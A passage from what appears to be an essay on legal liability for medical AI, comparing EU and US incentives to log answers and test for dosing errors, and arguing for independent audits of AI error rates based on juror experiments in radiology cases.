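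The EU's disclosure rules give companies an imperfect incentive to keep records, because they cover only evidence a company already has. A company that never logged its answers or tested for dosing errors may have little to disclose. The presumption for technically complex cases may still help the patient, and a company with no test results will have trouble rebutting it. In the US, internal tests that reveal a problem can become the patient's best evidence, so cautious lawyers have a reason to discourage testing unless courts also count the absence of tests against a company.

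The radiology experiments suggest a more useful incentive. Jurors in the brain bleed case were much more lenient toward a radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate, so hospitals have a legal reason to demand that figure from developers before buying. An independent auditor should supply the figure, because a developer would gain from choosing whichever figure looked best in court.
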